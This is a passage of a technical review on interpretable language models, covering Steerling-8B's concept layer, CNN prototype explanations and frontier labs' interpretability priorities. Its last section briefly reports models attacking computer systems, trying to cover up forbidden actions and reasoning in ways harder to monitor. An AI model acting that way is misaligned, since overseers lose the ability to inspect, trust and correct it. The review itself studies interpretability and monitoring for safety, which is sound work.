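*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that explains its outputs with concepts. The company behind the model, Guide Labs, offers it to users through its product Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability has few drawbacks.

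At each position in a text, a language model computes a long vector h and turns it into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Steerling's vocabulary has 100,281 tokens, so a gradient penalty on every score would be hopelessly expensive. Its design instead splits h just before the scores:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each kᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how active a named concept is, and Kᵢ is the vector the model learned for that concept. The second sum does the same for concepts the model found without labels. The remainder ε is the part of h that the two sums don't reproduce. The score for a token y is h·W_y, where W_y is the token's vector, so the score splits into the same three parts. A named concept contributes kᵢ·(Kᵢ·W_y) to the score.

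In SENN terms, kᵢ is the concept and Kᵢ·W_y is its coefficient, which depends on the token but not on the text. Suppose the concept "football" has an activation of 0.9 and a coefficient of 2 for the token "goal", so it contributes 1.8 to the token's score. If unnamed concepts add 0.9 and the remainder adds 0.3, the score is 3.0. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one score.

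#### Where the names come from

No list of concepts existed for this purpose, so the team built one. They used a language model to tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the resulting tags, about 500 million in all, into more than 33,000 concepts. A classifier then labeled the concepts throughout the training corpus of about 1.5 trillion tokens.

These labels apply to whole passages, without marking which words express the concept. Training therefore uses the probability that the concept is active somewhere in the passage. If its activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training pushes it towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if not.

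The team also had annotators rate a sample of the names. The annotators saw the words typical of a concept and rated how well several names fitted them, from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The machine-made names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50 and the names of similar concepts 2.72. This is much better evidence of readable concepts than a SENN with an autoencoder usually has. It shows that a name fits the words statistically linked to its label, but it does not show that the trained model's activation tracks only that concept.

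#### How much goes through the concepts

The split is exact because ε contains everything left over. Any set of vectors, even random ones, would give an exact split with a large enough remainder. Madsen and colleagues note that the parts always add back up to h. Unless someone edits one of the parts, the finished model therefore gives the same scores as it would without the concept layer. The remainder works like the freely varying offset that can absorb a SENN's whole prediction, so the size of the remainder matters far more than whether the sum is exact.

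Several parts of the training keep the remainder small. One loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones miss. Another penalizes repetition of the named concepts' information in the unnamed ones. Training also randomly drops parts of the remainder, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model can't depend on it too heavily.

Named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the base model's scores and 89.3% after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. These figures are only an upper limit on the share that passes through named concepts. There are about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, so the named share could be much smaller.

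The measure also ignores signs, since it compares only the sizes of the named, unnamed and remainder totals. If these are 5, −4 and 1, the concepts get 9/10, or 90%, although the score is 2 and the remainder supplies half of it. Builders who copy the design should report all three totals with their signs.

Removing the remainder would resolve this, but it weakens the model. In a trial with about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, was about 31% without the remainder and 36% with it. The remainder evidently contains information the model needs that the concepts don't capture.

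#### What it costs

Steerling's concept layer takes up 4% of the model's parameters. The base model averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained on 2 to 16 times the compute, average 57.8%. Madsen and colleagues report this as a relative gap of about 10%. The six models range from 48.2% for LLaMA 2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. The gap is wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling averages 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of five peers. The peers date from 2023 to early 2025, so even the best of them is far behind current models.

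Steerling also differs from its peers in compute, data and training method, so this comparison can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. Steerling learns to fill in masked words, whereas most of the peers predict the next word. A fairer test is to train the same network with and without the layer. Madsen and colleagues did this for many smaller models and conclude that the layer shifts the relation between compute and prediction error by a small amount that doesn't change with scale.

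The small models are an imperfect guide to larger ones, though, because the list of concepts has a fixed size. It makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters, which distorts the fitted trend. The trend still predicted Steerling's error fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72. No otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model was trained without concepts, so the increase in error from adding them was not measured directly.

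#### What a coefficient means here

Steerling's coefficients are exact slopes with respect to the kᵢ only. If kᵢ rises by 0.1 and the other parts of the sum stay fixed, the score changes by 0.1 times the coefficient. The coefficients don't give the effect of changing a word in the text, because every kᵢ and the remainder depend on the text through the entire network. To trace a score back to the input words, Steerling uses integrated gradients, a post hoc method. Its baseline is the embedding of the mask token, which the model has learned to treat as a missing word. This is better than a vector of zeros, which an ordinary language model never sees in training.

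The team also tried to steer the model by adding a concept's vector to its internal activity at earlier layers. At first, about a third of the concepts did not become active at any strength, even though the model used the same vectors to compute its scores. The team then added short training phases in which the model learned to respond to these added vectors.

A language model rated the text for fluency and for how strongly the concept appeared, and the combined score, out of a maximum of 2, rose from 1.02 to 1.15. Describing the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 with the earlier version. So a concept that contributes to the final sum doesn't automatically control the steps before it, and the builder has to train and test for that control separately.

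### Ordinary image networks as self-explaining models

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) prove in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* that an ordinary convolutional network already counts as self-explaining in a formal sense. Many of these networks compute a list of features at each location of an image, average the lists over all locations and apply a linear layer. Applying the linear layer at each location and then averaging the scores gives the same result, so the output is an exact sum of contributions from the locations.

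Suppose an image has two locations with the features (2, 0) and (0, 4), and the weights for the class "bird" are (3, 1). The average features are (1, 2), so the score is 5. The same weights give the two locations separate scores of 6 and 4, which also average 5. The class weights act as a prototype that the network compares with every location, and the location scores form a map of the evidence for "bird" that can be computed without retraining the network.

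The class weights are poor prototypes. A good prototype points in the same direction as the features of its class, with a cosine near 1, but these weights had cosines of only about 0.5 (an angle of around 60 degrees). They separate each class from the others but aren't typical of it.

Boubekki and Clemmensen's remedy is to freeze the network and replace its last layer. The k-means algorithm groups the training images of each class into a few clusters, and the centres of the clusters become the prototypes. A new image gets the class of the nearest prototype. In the version called B4, the comparison takes place at every location and the most common class wins. B234 also uses features from earlier layers, which give more detailed maps. The table shows test accuracies in percent for a ResNet34:

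| Last stage | MNIST | STL10 (objects) | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear layer | 99.4 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| k-means on averaged features | 99.4 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| B4 | 99.4 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| B234 | 98.5 | 77.9 | 52.8 |
| ProtoPNet, trained with its prototypes | 99.4 | 72.7 | 66.4 |

Replacing the last layer barely reduces accuracy when the prototypes use the averaged features, but training the prototypes together with the network reduces it a lot in these experiments. More detailed maps also lower accuracy, by 26 points on birds.

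These models fall between self-explaining and post hoc methods. Their explanations are added after training, like post hoc ones, but the new last stage uses the prototypes to make its prediction. They also show that the form of a SENN guarantees little. An ordinary ResNet already has the required additive sum, but its concepts are neither few nor readable. Its weights are exact slopes with respect to the averaged features, as in Q-SENN. The k-means versions lose this property, because moving an image slightly has no effect until a different prototype is nearest. Boubekki and Clemmensen measured accuracy and alignment, so we don't yet know whether people understand the prototypes.

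### Post hoc work on frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable models, mostly explain them after training, and their ambitions for this work have narrowed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned during 2025 from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to break models down into components and explain how these interact. The team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

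One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The other is that the need is urgent, because developers check models partly by reading their written reasoning, and newer models can do more without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators also need to know what a model was "thinking" when it attacked a real computer system or tried to cover up a forbidden action.

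Translating a model's internal activity into text is turning out to be feasible, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this. But Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

One of the tools, the Jacobian lens, uses the same mathematics as the gradient penalty. It averages Jacobians over many positions in many texts to get one linear map per layer that researchers can use to read out the concepts the model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve it by grouping similar internal states, fitting a Jacobian to each group and learning how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weighting mostly discards groups with noisy gradients. In their preliminary tests, the new version more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. As with SmoothGrad, however, an average may not match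 the slope at any particular input.

Madsen and colleagues object to the whole approach because a tool may find information that a model contains but never uses. They also cite work in which sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds found different features in the same model. Fixing the list of concepts before training avoids this second problem, since every training run uses the same list.

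The objection is sound, but Steerling's concept layer doesn't do what Lindsey describes. It sits after the rest of the network, so it shows which concepts were active when the model chose a word, but not how earlier layers produced them. Its named concepts mostly describe what a text is about. An unspoken plan to hide a forbidden action would appear under a name only if someone had labelled such plans in advance. Otherwise it would have to appear among the unnamed concepts or in the remainder. A developer could use both approaches on one model, with named concepts at the output and a post hoc tool for the layers before it. Madsen and colleagues estimate that a concept layer would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters, but the largest model they have trained with one has 8 billion parameters.
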